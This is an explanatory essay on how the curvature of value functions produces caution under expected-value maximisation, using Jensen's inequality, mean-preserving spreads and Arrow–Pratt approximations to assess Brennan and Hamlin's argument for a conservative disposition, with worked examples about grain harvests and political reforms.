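# Concave and convex value functions: when caution follows from maximising expected value

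## What is a value function, and why does its curvature bear on risk?

A value function assigns each possible outcome of a choice a number that represents how good it is. Philosophers and economists use value functions to compare options with uncertain outcomes. If value rises more and more slowly as some quantity grows, the function is concave, and an uncertain amount of that quantity is worth less than a guaranteed amount equal to its average. If value rises faster and faster, the function is convex, and the uncertain amount is worth more.

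An argument in political philosophy relies on this mathematics. Brennan and Hamlin (2004), in *Analytic Conservatism*, asked what a conservative disposition is and when it might be good to have, and identified a bias in favour of the status quo as a key component. As Taylor (2013) summarises it in *Analytic radicalism*, their case for such a disposition rests on concave value functions that produce "quasi-risk aversion", meaning that people who don't dislike risk as such behave much as if they did.

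### An agent with no dislike of risk

The agent in this argument is a consequentialist, someone who judges options only by their outcomes. A policy is anything the agent can choose, from a new tax to leaving things alone, and it leads to a probability distribution over outcomes, which lists what might happen and the chance of each. The agent multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and ranks policies by the sum, called the expected value. The agent therefore prefers a coin toss between outcomes worth 0 and 22, which has an expected value of 11, to a policy that is sure to bring an outcome worth 10. The expected value already includes the even chance of getting nothing, and the agent applies no further penalty for that risk. An agent who ranks policies this way is risk-neutral about value.

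Calculating an expected value makes sense only if the numbers lie on a cardinal scale, where the sizes of differences are meaningful. Going from 0 to 5 must be as large an improvement as going from 5 to 10. Ranking outcomes from best to worst is not enough. Philosophers disagree about what determines such a scale, and the answer matters a good deal.

A value function V converts outcomes, such as years of peace or tonnes of grain, into units of value. Suppose a village council cares about x, the number of sacks in the grain store after the harvest. Under the linear function V(x) = x/10, every sack adds the same amount, so 50 sacks are worth 5 and 100 sacks are worth 10. Under the concave function V(x) = √x, each further sack adds less than the one before, so the first 25 sacks add 5 and it takes another 75 to add 5 more. Under the convex function V(x) = x²/100, each further sack adds more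 than the one before, so the first 50 sacks add 25 and the next 50 add 75.

The terms "concave" and "convex" are not intuitive, and *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, an introductory essay, suggests "decelerating" and "accelerating" instead. Those names work for rising curves, but a concave curve can also climb to a peak and then fall ever more steeply. Such curves are common where V measures how close a society is to some ideal.

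### Jensen's inequality and the certainty equivalent

Suppose the council can choose between 50 sacks for certain and a coin toss that pays either nothing or 100 sacks. Both options average 50 sacks. With V(x) = √x, the sure harvest has a value of 7.07, while the toss has an expected value of 5, the average of 0 and 10. To maximise expected value, the council takes the sure harvest, because starting from 50 sacks, losing 50 lowers value by 7.07 and gaining 50 adds only 2.93.

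The general fact here is Jensen's inequality. For a concave V and any uncertain quantity X,

E[V(X)] ≤ V(E[X]),

where E stands for the average over the probability distribution. For a convex V the inequality runs the other way, and for a linear V the two sides are equal. The proof takes a few lines. Draw the tangent to the curve at the average of X. A concave curve never rises above its tangent, so the value of each outcome is at most the height of the tangent at that outcome. The average height of a straight line over a distribution is its height at the mean. At that point the tangent touches the curve, and its height there is V(E[X]).

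It helps to translate the loss back into sacks. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that is exactly as good as the gamble. O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, writes it as the inverse of the utility function applied to expected utility, which here means finding the x at which V(x) equals E[V(X)]. With the square-root function the toss is worth 5, and 25 sacks are worth 5, so the certainty equivalent is 25. The council would give up as many as 25 sacks of its average harvest to be rid of the uncertainty. Economists call that difference the risk premium, and *The Theory of Risk Aversion* defines it as the most income an agent would forgo for an allocation without risk. With the convex function the certainty equivalent is about 71 sacks, and the premium is negative: the council would have to be paid to give up the toss.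 (A peaked V complicates matters, since two different sure amounts, one on each side of the peak, may match the same gamble.)

*All About Concave and Convex Agents* describes an extremely convex case, an agent whose utility doubles with every unit of resources it gains. If it already held a large stock, it would accept a 999 in 1,000 chance of losing everything for a 1 in 1,000 chance of gaining ten more units, because ten doublings multiply its utility by 1,024.

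Economists would call the council with the square-root function risk-averse, because expected utility theory defines a risk-averse agent as one with a concave utility function. The term can mislead here, since the council is averse to risk in sacks of grain but neutral about risk in value. It is indifferent between a sure value of 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10.

### Comparing two uncertain policies

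Jensen's inequality compares a gamble with a certain outcome, but real policies seldom offer certainty. A council choosing between a modest reform and an ambitious one is comparing two gambles, and it needs a way to say that one has a wider spread of possible outcomes than the other.

*Increasing Risk* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1970) introduced the mean-preserving spread, which moves probability from the middle of a distribution to both ends while keeping the average the same. Suppose a harvest has even chances of yielding 36 or 64 sacks. Moving the probability at 36 down to 0 and the probability at 64 up to 100 gives even chances of 0 and 100, and the average is still 50. The table shows the expected value of each harvest under the three functions.

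| Harvest | Linear, x/10 | Concave, √x | Convex, x²/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 sacks for certain | 5 | 7.07 | 25 |
| 36 or 64 sacks, even chances | 5 | 7 | 26.96 |
| 0 or 100 sacks, even chances | 5 | 5 | 50 |

Rothschild and Stiglitz started with four plausible definitions of what makes a random quantity Y riskier than X: Y is X plus noise that averages zero whatever value X takes; everyone with a concave utility function prefers X to Y; Y has more weight in its tails; or Y has a larger variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Their main theorem is that the first three definitions order distributions in the same way. Variance orders them differently.

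One direction of the proof applies Jensen's inequality again. Suppose Y is X plus noise. When X is 36 sacks, the noise replaces them with a ticket that pays 100 sacks with a 36 per cent chance and nothing otherwise. The ticket pays 36 sacks on average, so under a concave V it is worth no more than 36 sacks for certain. The same is true when X is 64 sacks and the ticket pays 100 with a 64 per cent chance. Averaging over the two cases shows that X is worth at least as much as Y under any concave V. The other direction is harder, because it requires showing that if X is worth at least as much as Y under every concave function, a series of mean-preserving spreads leads from X to Y. *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk* (Abe, 2024) constructs such a series directly for gambles over finitely many sums of money. The original theorem covers distributions on a bounded range,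 which is a minor restriction for harvests.

The theorem is useful because it requires only that V be concave. Two council members may disagree about how sharply value levels off, but if both have concave functions they will agree on the narrower of two such distributions. The guarantee doesn't extend to other functions. Rothschild and Stiglitz also show that if V is neither concave nor convex over the whole range, expected value can move first one way and then the other as a distribution widens. A council with such a V can have no general policy towards risk and has to look at where on the curve the possible outcomes fall.

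### Why variance can mislead

A concave V does not always favour the policy with less variance, the usual measure of spread. For example, two harvests might both average 90 sacks. The first has a 10 per cent chance of yielding nothing and a 90 per cent chance of yielding 100 sacks, so its variance is 900. The second has a 90 per cent chance of yielding 75 sacks and a 10 per cent chance of yielding 225, so its variance is 2,025. If V is the square root of the number of sacks, the first harvest has an expected value of 9 and the second has an expected value of about 9.29, so V favours the second despite its higher variance.

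Variance gives equal weight to outcomes equally far above and below the mean, while a curve such as √x is much steeper near zero. One harvest has the lower worst outcome and the other has the higher best outcome, so neither is a mean-preserving spread of the other, and concave functions can disagree about which is better. Suppose value rises in step with the harvest up to 100 sacks and then stays flat, perhaps because the store holds no more. This function is also concave, and under it the harvest that can fail has the higher expected value, 90 sacks against 77.5.

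Rothschild and Stiglitz's ordering is partial. Whenever it leaves two distributions with the same mean unranked, some concave function gives one the higher expected value and some other concave function gives it to the other. Variance ranks every pair, but sometimes wrongly. It agrees with expected value for all distributions only if V is quadratic. It also agrees if the distributions under comparison are all shifted or stretched versions of a single shape. The economist James Tobin had examined that case, but Rothschild and Stiglitz regard it as a very severe restriction. It does seem severe for political reforms, where the bad surprises are often of a different kind from the good ones.

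### A rule of thumb for small risks

Variance still earns its place when risks are small. Suppose that a policy aims at x and misses by an error e that averages zero. Near x, any smooth V looks like a parabola:

V(x + e) ≈ V(x) + V′(x)·e + ½V″(x)·e².

V′ is the slope of the curve and V″ is its curvature, which is negative where V is concave and positive where V is convex. Now take the average of both sides. The slope term vanishes because e averages zero, and the average of e² is the variance, so

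E[V(x + e)] ≈ V(x) + ½V″(x) × variance.

The loss from uncertainty is then half the curvature times the variance. Dividing by the slope converts this loss into sacks and gives a risk premium of about ½ × (−V″/V′) × variance. The textbook chapter *Risk Aversion* derives the result in this way. The ratio −V″/V′ is the Arrow–Pratt measure of risk aversion, named after Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt. Pratt's *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (1964) relates this local measure to the premium someone would pay to avoid a given risk.

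The Arrow–Pratt formula is accurate for small risks but can be far off for large ones. For the square-root function at 50 sacks, the ratio of curvature to slope is 0.01. Even chances of 36 and 64 have a variance of 196, so the formula gives a premium of 0.98 sacks, close to the true premium of 1. Even chances of 0 and 100 have a variance of 2,500, so the formula gives 12.5 sacks, half the true premium of 25. The expansion of expected value treats the curvature as constant across the range of likely errors, which is exactly right for a quadratic V. Dividing by the slope at x then treats the slope as constant between x and the certainty equivalent, which is only roughly right even for a quadratic. Both assumptions are close to true when the errors are too small for the slope or curvature to change much. Watt and Gunby (2021), in *A new approximation for the risk premium with large risks*, treat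 the formula as valid for small risks only and offer a replacement. In arguments about caution in politics, the formula can therefore show that a small change carries little penalty, but it is a poor guide to the penalty on an ambitious reform, whose errors may be large.

### What is on the horizontal axis?

So far x has been a quantity of grain, but writers on this subject put different things on the horizontal axis and still call the resulting curves "concave" or "convex".

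In *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, the value function takes the amount of resources an agent controls and returns how good an outcome the agent could reach with them. More resources are generally better, so the curve rises throughout, and the only question is whether its slope decreases as resources grow.

Brennan and Hamlin put a feature of the resulting world on the horizontal axis. O'Hara (2014), in *Conservatism, Epistemology, Risk and Mind*, describes their view that value falls as the actual society departs from an ideal one, steeply for the committed ideologue and more gently for the conservative. The feature might be, for example, how much power lies with central government. Too little and too much may both be bad, and the curve peaks somewhere in between.

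The axis can also be the amount of a policy that someone applies, such as a tax rate or the length of a canal. A reader's comment beneath *All About Concave and Convex Agents* points to a 2020 essay in which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, discusses whether the best setting on this axis is a compromise or an extreme. The same comment shows how this question can overlap with the one about resources. When someone chooses how to divide 100 sacks between two villages, the curvature over the resource decides whether a compromise is best. If each village has the square-root function, an equal split gives a total value of 14.1 and giving everything to one village gives 10. If each has the convex function x²/100, the equal split gives 50 and giving everything to one village gives 100.

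That connection does not hold in general, and curvature on one axis cannot settle curvature on another. Suppose that digging a fraction a of a canal yields 100a⁴ sacks, because little water reaches the fields until the canal is nearly complete. With V = √x, the value of digging a fraction a is 10a². Value is concave in grain and convex in canal. Half a canal is worth 2.5, while a coin toss between no canal and a whole one is worth 5. If f(a) is the outcome of applying an amount a of some policy, the curvature of value over that amount is

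V″(f(a)) × f′(a)² + V′(f(a)) × f″(a).

The curvature of V affects only the left-hand term. The right-hand term depends on how the world responds to the policy, and it can outweigh the left-hand term.

Yet even after the canal is complete, variation in the number of sacks the village harvests around a given average lowers expected value, just as it did before. Jensen's inequality applies to whichever quantity is uncertain. Someone who argues from "value is concave" to "we should be careful" therefore needs to say what value is concave in and whether the policy makes that quantity uncertain.

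### Two sources of caution

A cautious posture is a standing preference for the status quo, or for modest policies whose outcomes vary little, over ambitious policies whose outcomes vary a lot. The word "posture" refers only to conduct, whatever its source. O'Hara quotes later work in which Brennan and Hamlin describe a "postural" conservative as someone who recognises the same values as other people but takes a different attitude towards them.

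Uncertainty alone does not justify caution. O'Hara notes that a politician who is unsure what a policy will do might well go ahead with it, since it could turn out much better than expected. That reasoning is hard to fault for an agent with a linear V, because good and bad surprises of equal size and likelihood cancel out. Caution requires the bad surprises to weigh more.

In derived caution, that extra weight comes from the values of the outcomes, together with the agent's beliefs. For example, the council with the square-root function is indifferent between the toss for 100 sacks and 25 sacks for certain, so it would take 26 sacks over the toss and the toss over 24 sacks. Anyone who maximises expected value with the same V and probabilities must have the same preferences.

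Built-in caution comes from the decision rule. Suppose a second council has the same V and also believes the coin is fair, but its rule gives the bad result a weight of 0.6 and the good one a weight of 0.4. It scores the toss at 4, so it would accept any sure amount above 16 sacks instead. That threshold is 34 sacks below the toss's average, with 25 due to the curvature of V and 9 to the rule. This is a rank-dependent utility model, in which the weight of an outcome depends on how it ranks among the others. Wakker and Yang (2019), in *A powerful tool for analyzing concave/convex utility and weighting functions*, show that under expected utility, a standard preference for mixing prospects corresponds to concave utility alone. In a rank-dependent model, the same preference also requires the weights to have a certain shape.

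The two sources can be hard to tell apart by observing someone's choices. An expected-value maximiser who thought the coin biased, with only a 40 per cent chance of the 100 sacks, would also be indifferent between the toss and 16 sacks. Wakker and Yang make the general point that certainty equivalents depend on beliefs as well as on attitudes to risk. We cannot infer the shape of someone's V from the gambles they refuse without knowing what they believe and what rule they follow.

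The distinction is hardest to maintain under deep uncertainty, when an agent has no well-founded single probability distribution over outcomes, or no complete list of the outcomes. Operations researchers and engineers use the term for decision problems with very poor evidence. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) quote an encyclopedia definition that covers cases where people can list several plausible possibilities but cannot say which is likelier, and worse cases where "what is known is only that we do not know". They relate deep uncertainty to two notions from decision theory, ambiguity, in which an agent's evidence does not single out one probability distribution, and unawareness, in which an agent has failed to think of some relevant possibility.

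Calculating an expected value requires a probability for every outcome, and under deep uncertainty an agent has little evidence for those probabilities. It could settle on some set of probabilities, however shaky, and maximise as usual, in which case any caution it shows is still derived from V and the probabilities. Or it could change its rule. Mogensen and Thorstad report that many analysts of deep uncertainty find expected-value maximisation unhelpful when evidence is so thin, and tend to favour robust satisficing, which means, roughly, choosing an option that does reasonably well across a wide range of plausible scenarios. Adopting a more cautious rule may be sensible, but the caution then needs a separate defence, because the value of the outcomes does not supply one. Assessing any caution recommended to a consequentialist therefore involves asking whether it is derived or built into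 the rule, and what would have to be true of V and the probabilities for it to be derived.

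## How can concavity alone favour the status quo or a modest reform?

Brennan and Hamlin's argument, as Taylor restates it, assumes that the agent is risk-neutral about value and that V is concave over states of society. It also relies on the political facts that we know the status quo is feasible, because it exists, and that a reform may miss its target and leave society in a state nobody intended.

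The value of the status quo is known, but a reform's results are uncertain, and with a concave value function this uncertainty lowers the reform's expected value (Jensen's inequality). The agent will therefore attempt a reform only if its target is better than the status quo by more than this loss. Her quasi-risk aversion is her rejection of reforms whose targets are better than the status quo, but not by enough to make up for the loss.

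Brooks (2015), in *Analytic conservatism and analytic radicalism*, calls this argument the "so-called convexity argument", although its value function is concave. The label may come from geometry, since the region under a concave curve is a convex set.

The point about feasibility comes from economics. An economist who advises on taxes will usually ask which taxes the authorities could collect before asking which would be ideal. Brennan and Hamlin base their analysis on a link between this concern and the conservative's attachment to the status quo. The status quo must be feasible, since it already exists, but that proves little about how good it is. In Liberty Matters' *The Value of Conservative Liberalism* (2020), the philosopher Michael Huemer points out that social practices can survive because they spread easily, even if they harm people. And if bad reforms create interest groups that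 defend them, parts of the status quo may be bad reforms that survived for that reason. The argument from concavity is compatible with all this, because it assumes that the status quo is predictable, not that it is good.

### A disposition that leaves the ideal open

Brennan and Hamlin describe conservatism as a disposition, which is a habit of mind that someone brings to every proposal. In the definition that O'Hara quotes, it grants the status quo "a normative authority by virtue of its being the status quo". Someone with this disposition starts out favouring existing arrangements and expects reformers to make their case.

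The disposition is compatible with many political ideals, including liberalism, socialism and feminism, because it concerns how readily society should give up existing arrangements to pursue its ends, not which ends it should pursue. O'Hara mentions David Cameron, then Britain's prime minister, who described himself as a liberal conservative.

Suppose that a scale measures how much the state does, and that the status quo stands at 3. A liberal thinks the ideal is 0 and values outcomes at V(x) = 100 − x². A socialist thinks the ideal is 6 and values them at 100 − (x − 6)². They want to move in opposite directions, but both value the status quo at 91. Their functions also have the same curvature, so a given amount of uncertainty costs them the same, and if one of them has reason to be cautious then so does the other. (An idealist whose V plunges as soon as society leaves the ideal and then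 levels off has a function that is convex on either side of the ideal, and no such reason.)

Bushnell (2022), in *Order and the Reason to be Conservative*, describes conservatism of this kind as "adjectival" because it modifies whatever values a person already has. Clarke (2017), in *A Prospect Theory Approach to Understanding Conservatism*, argues instead that conservatives are conservative because they lack definite political ideals. He draws on prospect theory, the psychological theory that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. As Bushnell explains it, people without an ideal use the status quo as their reference point and avoid risks when a change promises only to add to what they have. Clarke may be right about the psychology of actual conservatives, but Brennan and Hamlin's argument requires only that someone with an ideal could have a reason for caution.

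It would be odd to call some people with such a reason conservatives. O'Hara discusses Hilda, a communist invented by the political theorist Martin Beckstein, who joins Germany's centre-right Christian Democrats because she expects communist policies to fail and delay the revolution. Beckstein calls her risk-averse but not a conservative. O'Hara also denies that she is a conservative, because Hilda is too sure of her own theory of society. The label matters little to a consequentialist, who asks how Hilda should act given her values and beliefs.

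Concavity does not justify favouring the status quo "by virtue of its being the status quo". Someone who maximises expected value favours the status quo because its results are easier to predict. If a similar country next door has used a different tax system for fifty years, that system deserves much the same credit. In an undergraduate thesis, *Disputing an Analytic Construct of Philosophical Conservatism*, Evans (2012) criticises valuing the status quo as trivial and arbitrary. That criticism may be fair to someone who values arrangements merely because they exist, but the liberal's V assigns no extra value to an arrangement for existing.

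Other accounts of status quo bias don't rely on concavity. Nebel's *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* discusses the view that it is rational to be biased towards valuable things that already exist. This view may justify status quo bias by appealing to what people should value. *Status quo bias in decision making* reports questionnaire experiments that presented the same choices either with neutral labels or with one option described as the status quo. People stuck with the status quo more often than the standard model of choice predicts. Concavity does not explain an effect of labels alone, because the outcomes and their probabilities are the same in both versions.

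### How far to go when a reform may miss

The liberal wants to move society from 3 to 0. Suppose that any reform misses its target by an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of s (the square root of its variance). V is quadratic with a curvature of −2, so the expected loss from this error equals its variance, and a reform aimed at 0 has an expected value of 100 − s². Staying at 3 has a value of 91, so the reform is better only if s is below 3. With s = 2 its expected value is 96. With s = 4 it is 84, so the liberal turns down a reform aimed at her own ideal, even though she expects it to hit that ideal on average.

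Ignorance may not be a reason for caution. In his Liberty Matters essay, Huemer imagines a radical who argues that if we know little, we may be underestimating the value of reforms just as easily as overestimating it. Bushnell reports that Brennan and Hamlin themselves think it reasonable to respond to great uncertainty by experimenting to gather information, and that they cite John Stuart Mill's "experiments in living".

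The radical's reply works for a linear V but not for the liberal's concave one. A reform aimed halfway to her ideal, at 1.5, would be worth 97.75 to her if it hit its target. An error of 1.5 towards the ideal would add 2.25 to that value, but the same error away from it would subtract 6.75. If the reform aimed at the ideal, an error in either direction would reduce its value.

So far the size of the error has been the same for every reform, but ambitious reforms usually go wrong by more. Let the standard deviation be k(3 − t) for a reform aimed at t, so that k is the typical error per unit of distance. The expected value of the reform is then

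100 − t² − k²(3 − t)².

The t² is the price of stopping short of the ideal, and k²(3 − t)² is the price of uncertainty. The derivative with respect to t is −2t + 2k²(3 − t), and setting it to zero gives the best target,

t = 3k²/(1 + k²).

| Error per unit of distance, k | Best target | Value of the best reform | Value of the full leap to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 98.2 | 97.75 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 95.5 | 91 |
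| 2 | 2.4 | 92.8 | 64 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 91.9 | 19 |

For k = 1, going halfway is worth 95.5, while the full leap is worth 91, the same as staying. The socialist, whose ideal is 6, would go halfway in the other direction, to 4.5. For k = 2, the best step is 0.6 units long, out of a possible 3, and even a partial step is worse than doing nothing if it is longer than 1.2 units.

This expected value has the same form as an equation in Brennan and Hamlin's paper. O'Hara quotes what they call "one possible 'reduced form' of conservatism":

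W(X) = V(X) − a(S − X)².

S is the status quo, X is some other state of society, a is a positive number, and W is the overall value that the conservative gives to X. O'Hara reads the equation as adding a little friction to reform. He imagines social scientists who measure the value of an institution at 15 units per person, and a conservative who adds 5 because it exists. A replacement worth 21 still beats the total of 20, and O'Hara finds it very odd for a conservative to accept the replacement on those grounds. He thinks a conservative would deny that anyone can fill in these numbers.

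In the worked example, a reform aimed at t is worth V(t) − k²(3 − t)², which is W with a equal to k². The liberal has no attachment to the status quo but behaves as if she did, and this apparent attachment is stronger the more badly reforms tend to miss. If better knowledge brought k towards zero, her penalty on change would disappear, whereas someone attached to the status quo for its own sake would keep theirs. O'Hara's doubt about the numbers still applies, because the liberal needs some estimate of k.

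Governments can also reform more than once. Suppose k = 1, and the liberal goes halfway, sees where society has landed, and then goes half the remaining distance. The expected squared distance from the ideal starts at 9 and halves with each round, so expected value is 95.5 after one round, 97.75 after two and about 98.9 after three. O'Hara (2016), in *Conservatism, Epistemology and Value*, similarly recommends that change be incremental, reversible where possible, and "rigorously evaluated before the next incremental step".

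Evaluation matters because, if the same mistaken theory lies behind every step, the errors will all be in the same direction. A government that never checks its position can then go as far wrong in ten small steps as in one large one. Mill's experiments also fit this scheme if they are small enough that a failure does little harm and someone studies the results.

### When standing still is best

In the example, some reform always beats the status quo. Near x = 3, V rises by about 6 per unit of progress, so a small step of length m gains about 6m, while the error subtracts k²m². Halving the step halves the gain but quarters the loss from error, so a small enough step is worth taking however large k is. The same is true of the equation for W, because its penalty also shrinks with the square of the distance. If V is smooth and society is not already at the top of the curve, concavity supports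 small steps. It supports standing still only if even a small change brings substantial error or other losses.

Suppose that any reform causes some disruption, which adds a fixed variance c to the variance that grows with distance. The best step then gains 9/(1 + k²) − c. With k = 1, keeping the status quo is best once c exceeds 4.5, a standard deviation of about 2.1. A fixed loss of 4.5 units of value from drafting and implementing a law would have the same effect.

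The variance might also grow in proportion to the distance rather than to its square, as it would if a reform consisted of many separate changes, each with its own independent error. If the variance is v per unit of distance, a step of length m has an expected gain of 6m − m² − vm, which is never positive if v is 6 or more. That is a lot of error for small changes, since with v = 6 a reform meant to move society by 0.01 would typically miss by about 0.24.

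Keeping the status quo can also be best if V has a sharp bend there. Suppose that each unit of progress from 3 adds 2 and each unit of decline subtracts 8. A reform is meant to move society forward by m, but it has even chances of landing 3m ahead or m behind. The expected change in value is 3m − 4m = −m, which is a loss however small the reform is. Prospect theory uses a curve with such a bend at the reference point. But for a function that assigns values to states of society, it would be a strange coincidence if the bend came exactly at society's current state, unless the agent valued the status quo for its own sake.

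Social conventions give a more practical reason to expect losses from even small changes. In *Practical conservatism*, Brennan and Hamlin defend a preference for the status quo by appealing to facts about conventions rather than to any specifically conservative value. Bushnell recounts their example of Sweden's switch from driving on the left to the right, which voters rejected in a referendum and legislation later imposed. Even if the new convention would be better, the transition may be long and expensive.

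Gradual reform does not help in this case, because a road on which half the drivers keep left is much worse than one on which they all keep left or all keep right. If the horizontal axis is the share of drivers who keep right, value is high at both ends and much lower in between, so it is not concave. The choice is between staying and switching all at once, and the case for staying depends on the cost of the switch.

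### The status quo is risky too

The argument compares an uncertain reform with a known state, but nobody knows exactly what will happen if the government leaves things alone. Bushnell calls the status quo "really a vector", because it includes where society is heading as well as where it stands. He also notes that doing nothing can have unintended consequences. A country whose pension fund is running out of money still faces uncertainty if it leaves the pension system as it is.

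The objection is correct, but how much it changes depends on whether a reform would remove the uncertainty. Suppose that wars, inventions and harvests move society around with a standard deviation of 2 whatever the government does. The status quo is then worth 87, and a reform aimed at 0 is worth 96 − s² if its errors are independent of these shocks. The shocks lower both values by 4, so the reform is still better only if s is below 3. With a quadratic V, background uncertainty cancels out of the comparison, and only the uncertainty that a policy adds or removes matters. If the reform would shield society from the shocks, it is worth 100 − s², which is better than the status quo if s is below about 3.6.

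Decay strengthens the case for reform further. If society will drift from 3 to 5 unless someone acts, doing nothing is worth 75. A reform that reliably prevents the drift and aims at 0 with a fixed error has a higher expected value if s is below 5. If instead the drift will add 2 whatever happens, and the error grows with distance at k = 1, the best step grows from 1.5 to 2.5. A cautious government facing decline should therefore reform more than it would in stable conditions.

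Conservatives can reply that people have long lived with existing institutions and have seen how they respond to trouble, so the outcomes of keeping them usually have a narrower spread than those of an untried alternative. This is plausible for old institutions in stable conditions, but less so when conditions are changing in ways those institutions have never faced. Concavity does not favour the status quo as such, and when inaction has the wider spread, the same argument favours action.

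O'Hara says that a conservative might welcome innovation in a country such as Syria in 2016, because there is less to lose when things are already terrible. That is sensible, but his reason doesn't hold for the liberal's V. Moving from 3 to 4 lowers V by 7, while moving from 8 to 9 lowers it by 17, because a concave curve gets steeper further from its peak. There would be less to lose only if the curve levelled off at the bottom.

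She does have more to gain from a leap when society starts in a bad state. With a fixed error, a leap from 8 to 0 beats staying whenever s is below 8, whereas a leap from 3 to 0 does so only when s is below 3. If errors grow with distance, however, the larger error of a longer leap cancels this advantage, and the leap beats staying only if k is below 1, wherever society starts.

### Errors that do not average out

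The calculations above also assume that errors average zero. If reforms aimed at 0 land at b on average, they are worth 100 − b² − s², so they beat the status quo only if b² + s² is below 9. A government that knows about the bias can correct for it, for example by aiming 1 unit short if past reforms went 1 unit too far. If the government suspects a bias but doesn't know its direction, the bias adds to the spread. Equal chances of b = 1 and b = −1 add 1 to the variance and lower the largest acceptable s from 3 to about 2.8.

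People can also be wrong about the starting point. O'Hara claims that reformers typically undervalue the current state of society, and quotes Edmund Burke's remark that critics have trouble "discovering the defects of what has not existed" [sic]. Suppose the liberal thinks society is at 3 when it is really at 2, which is worth 96. A reform aimed at 0 with s = 2.5 is worth 93.75, so she expects a gain of 2.75 but suffers a loss of 2.25. The error can also go the other way, as Huemer's radical points out, since people may overestimate the value of the status quo and underestimate its risks. Which mistake is more common is an empirical question that can't be settled by looking at V.

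Huemer's own argument for caution in the Liberty Matters essay is based on regression to the mean. He argues that large changes should on average move a society closer to the average human society, which is terrible compared with a prosperous liberal one. If we are as bad at predicting the effects of reforms as he thinks, we should start by presuming that any large change will have about the average effect of large changes.

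Suppose in the example that the average human society stands at 8, and that a reform aimed at 0 is pulled a quarter of the way towards that point, so that it lands on average at 2. The reform's expected value is 96 − s², where s is the spread, so it beats the status quo only if s is below about 2.2. If the pull is three-eighths or more, the reform lands on average at 3 or beyond and never beats the status quo, even with no spread.

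This reason for caution doesn't depend on concavity, since someone whose value fell in a straight line from 0 to 8 would also refuse a reform expected to land beyond 3. The caution comes from beliefs about where reforms lead, so it is still derived, but it is not quasi-risk aversion. It favours the status quo only in societies that are doing better than average, and Huemer accepts that people in societies that are doing badly should be reformers. The argument is weakest in presuming that a proposed reform resembles the average large change. A reform that copies a neighbour's successful policy comes with its own evidence, and the average matters less as that evidence grows.

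## Is the caution derived, or was it put in with the value function?

The liberal turns down risky reforms because her value function, V(x) = 100 − x², is concave. With a different function, accepting them could have maximised her expected value. Brennan and Hamlin's *Conservatism, idealism and cardinality* (2006) compares a conservative with an idealist. The conservative's value falls slowly near the ideal and faster further away, while the idealist's falls steeply at first and then flattens, because she considers one flawed society about as bad as another.

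### Two people who rank every outcome alike

Suppose the idealist shares the liberal's ideal of 0 but values outcomes at W(x) = 100/(1 + |x|), where |x| is the distance from the ideal. (This is not the W in the "reduced form" above.) Both functions fall as the distance grows, so the two women agree on which of any two societies is better. Society is at 3, and they can either leave it there or toss a coin that moves it to 0 or to 6.

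| Option | Liberal, V | Idealist, W |
|---|---|---|
| The ideal, 0 | 100 | 100 |
| The status quo, 3 | 91 | 25 |
| The worse society, 6 | 64 | 14.3 |
| Coin toss between 0 and 6 | 82 | 57.1 |

The liberal stays and the idealist tosses, and neither is close to indifferent. The liberal prefers any society within 4.2 of the ideal to the toss, while the idealist prefers only those within 0.75.

Both women rank the outcomes in the same order, so the order cannot explain their disagreement. If a scale records only order, we can stretch it in any way that preserves the order, and one such stretching, W = 100/(1 + √(100 − V)), turns V into W. On a cardinal scale, we can change only the zero and the unit, as when we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. If the liberal doubles all her values and adds 10, staying is worth 192 and the toss 174, so she still stays. To tell the two women apart without offering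 them a gamble, we would have to ask how they compare the sizes of improvements. For the liberal, going from 6 to 3 is three times as large an improvement as going from 3 to 0 (27 against 9), while for the idealist it is about a seventh as large (10.7 against 75).

Whether someone is cautious depends on whether the slope of their value function grows or shrinks with distance. O'Hara summarises the contrast as one between steep and shallow slopes, but steepness makes no difference. Multiplying V by 10 makes it far steeper than W at 3 and changes none of the liberal's choices. Someone with the straight line 100 − 10|x| is indifferent between staying at 3 and tossing a coin for 0 or 6, and would still be indifferent if the line were ten times as steep.

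The idealist does not favour gambling everywhere either. If society were already at her ideal, 0, a coin toss that would move it by 1 in either direction would lower its value by 1 for the liberal and by 50 for the idealist, so she would defend the status quo there more strongly than the liberal would.

The idealist's kind of value function also affects what she does when nothing is uncertain. *Ideological perfectionism*, a paper on the costs of straying from one's ideal, calls the shape a concave cost, because value falls steeply and then levels off as the cost rises steeply and then levels off. According to the paper, people with such costs tend to give up on their morals if they cannot follow them fully. Suppose society is at 6 and each unit of progress takes effort that lowers a campaigner's value by 5 units. The liberal campaigns until society reaches 2.5, where further progress is no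 longer worth the effort. The idealist campaigns all the way to 0 if she can. If she can get no further than 3, she doesn't campaign at all, because she would gain 10.7 for an effort of 15.

Assuming that utility is concave doesn't require a fully cardinal scale. Mandler (2006), in *Cardinality versus Ordinality*, ranks assumptions about utility by how much measurement they need, and places concavity between the ordinal and the cardinal. Someone at x = 3, for instance, might be unsure whether value is 100 − x² or −x⁴, but still know that it is concave and so refuse the toss between 0 and 6. She would need to know more if the coin offered 0 or 4, because the first function favours that toss (92 against 91) and the second favours staying at 3 (−81 against −128).

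### Changing the horizontal scale

A harvest can be counted in sacks, but there is no natural unit for how much a state does. Suppose a researcher measures the same societies by y = x³, so that 0, 3 and 6 become 0, 27 and 216. Every society keeps its value, which in the new units is 100 − y^(2/3), and that curve is convex for positive y. The liberal's function has changed from concave to convex, although she values each society exactly as before. She still refuses the toss between 0 and 216, because its expected value is 82 and the value of a certain 27 is 91.

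Relabelling changes the explanation of her caution. Suppose a reform is meant to leave society at 3 but is equally likely to leave it at 2 or 4. Its expected value is 90, one unit less than if it were sure to hit its target. Measured in x, the errors average zero, so the whole loss comes from concavity. If we use y = x³ instead, the target is 27 and the possible outcomes are 8 and 64, which average 36. That average is worse than the target, which lowers the value by 1.9 units, while the convexity of the curve raises it by 0.9.

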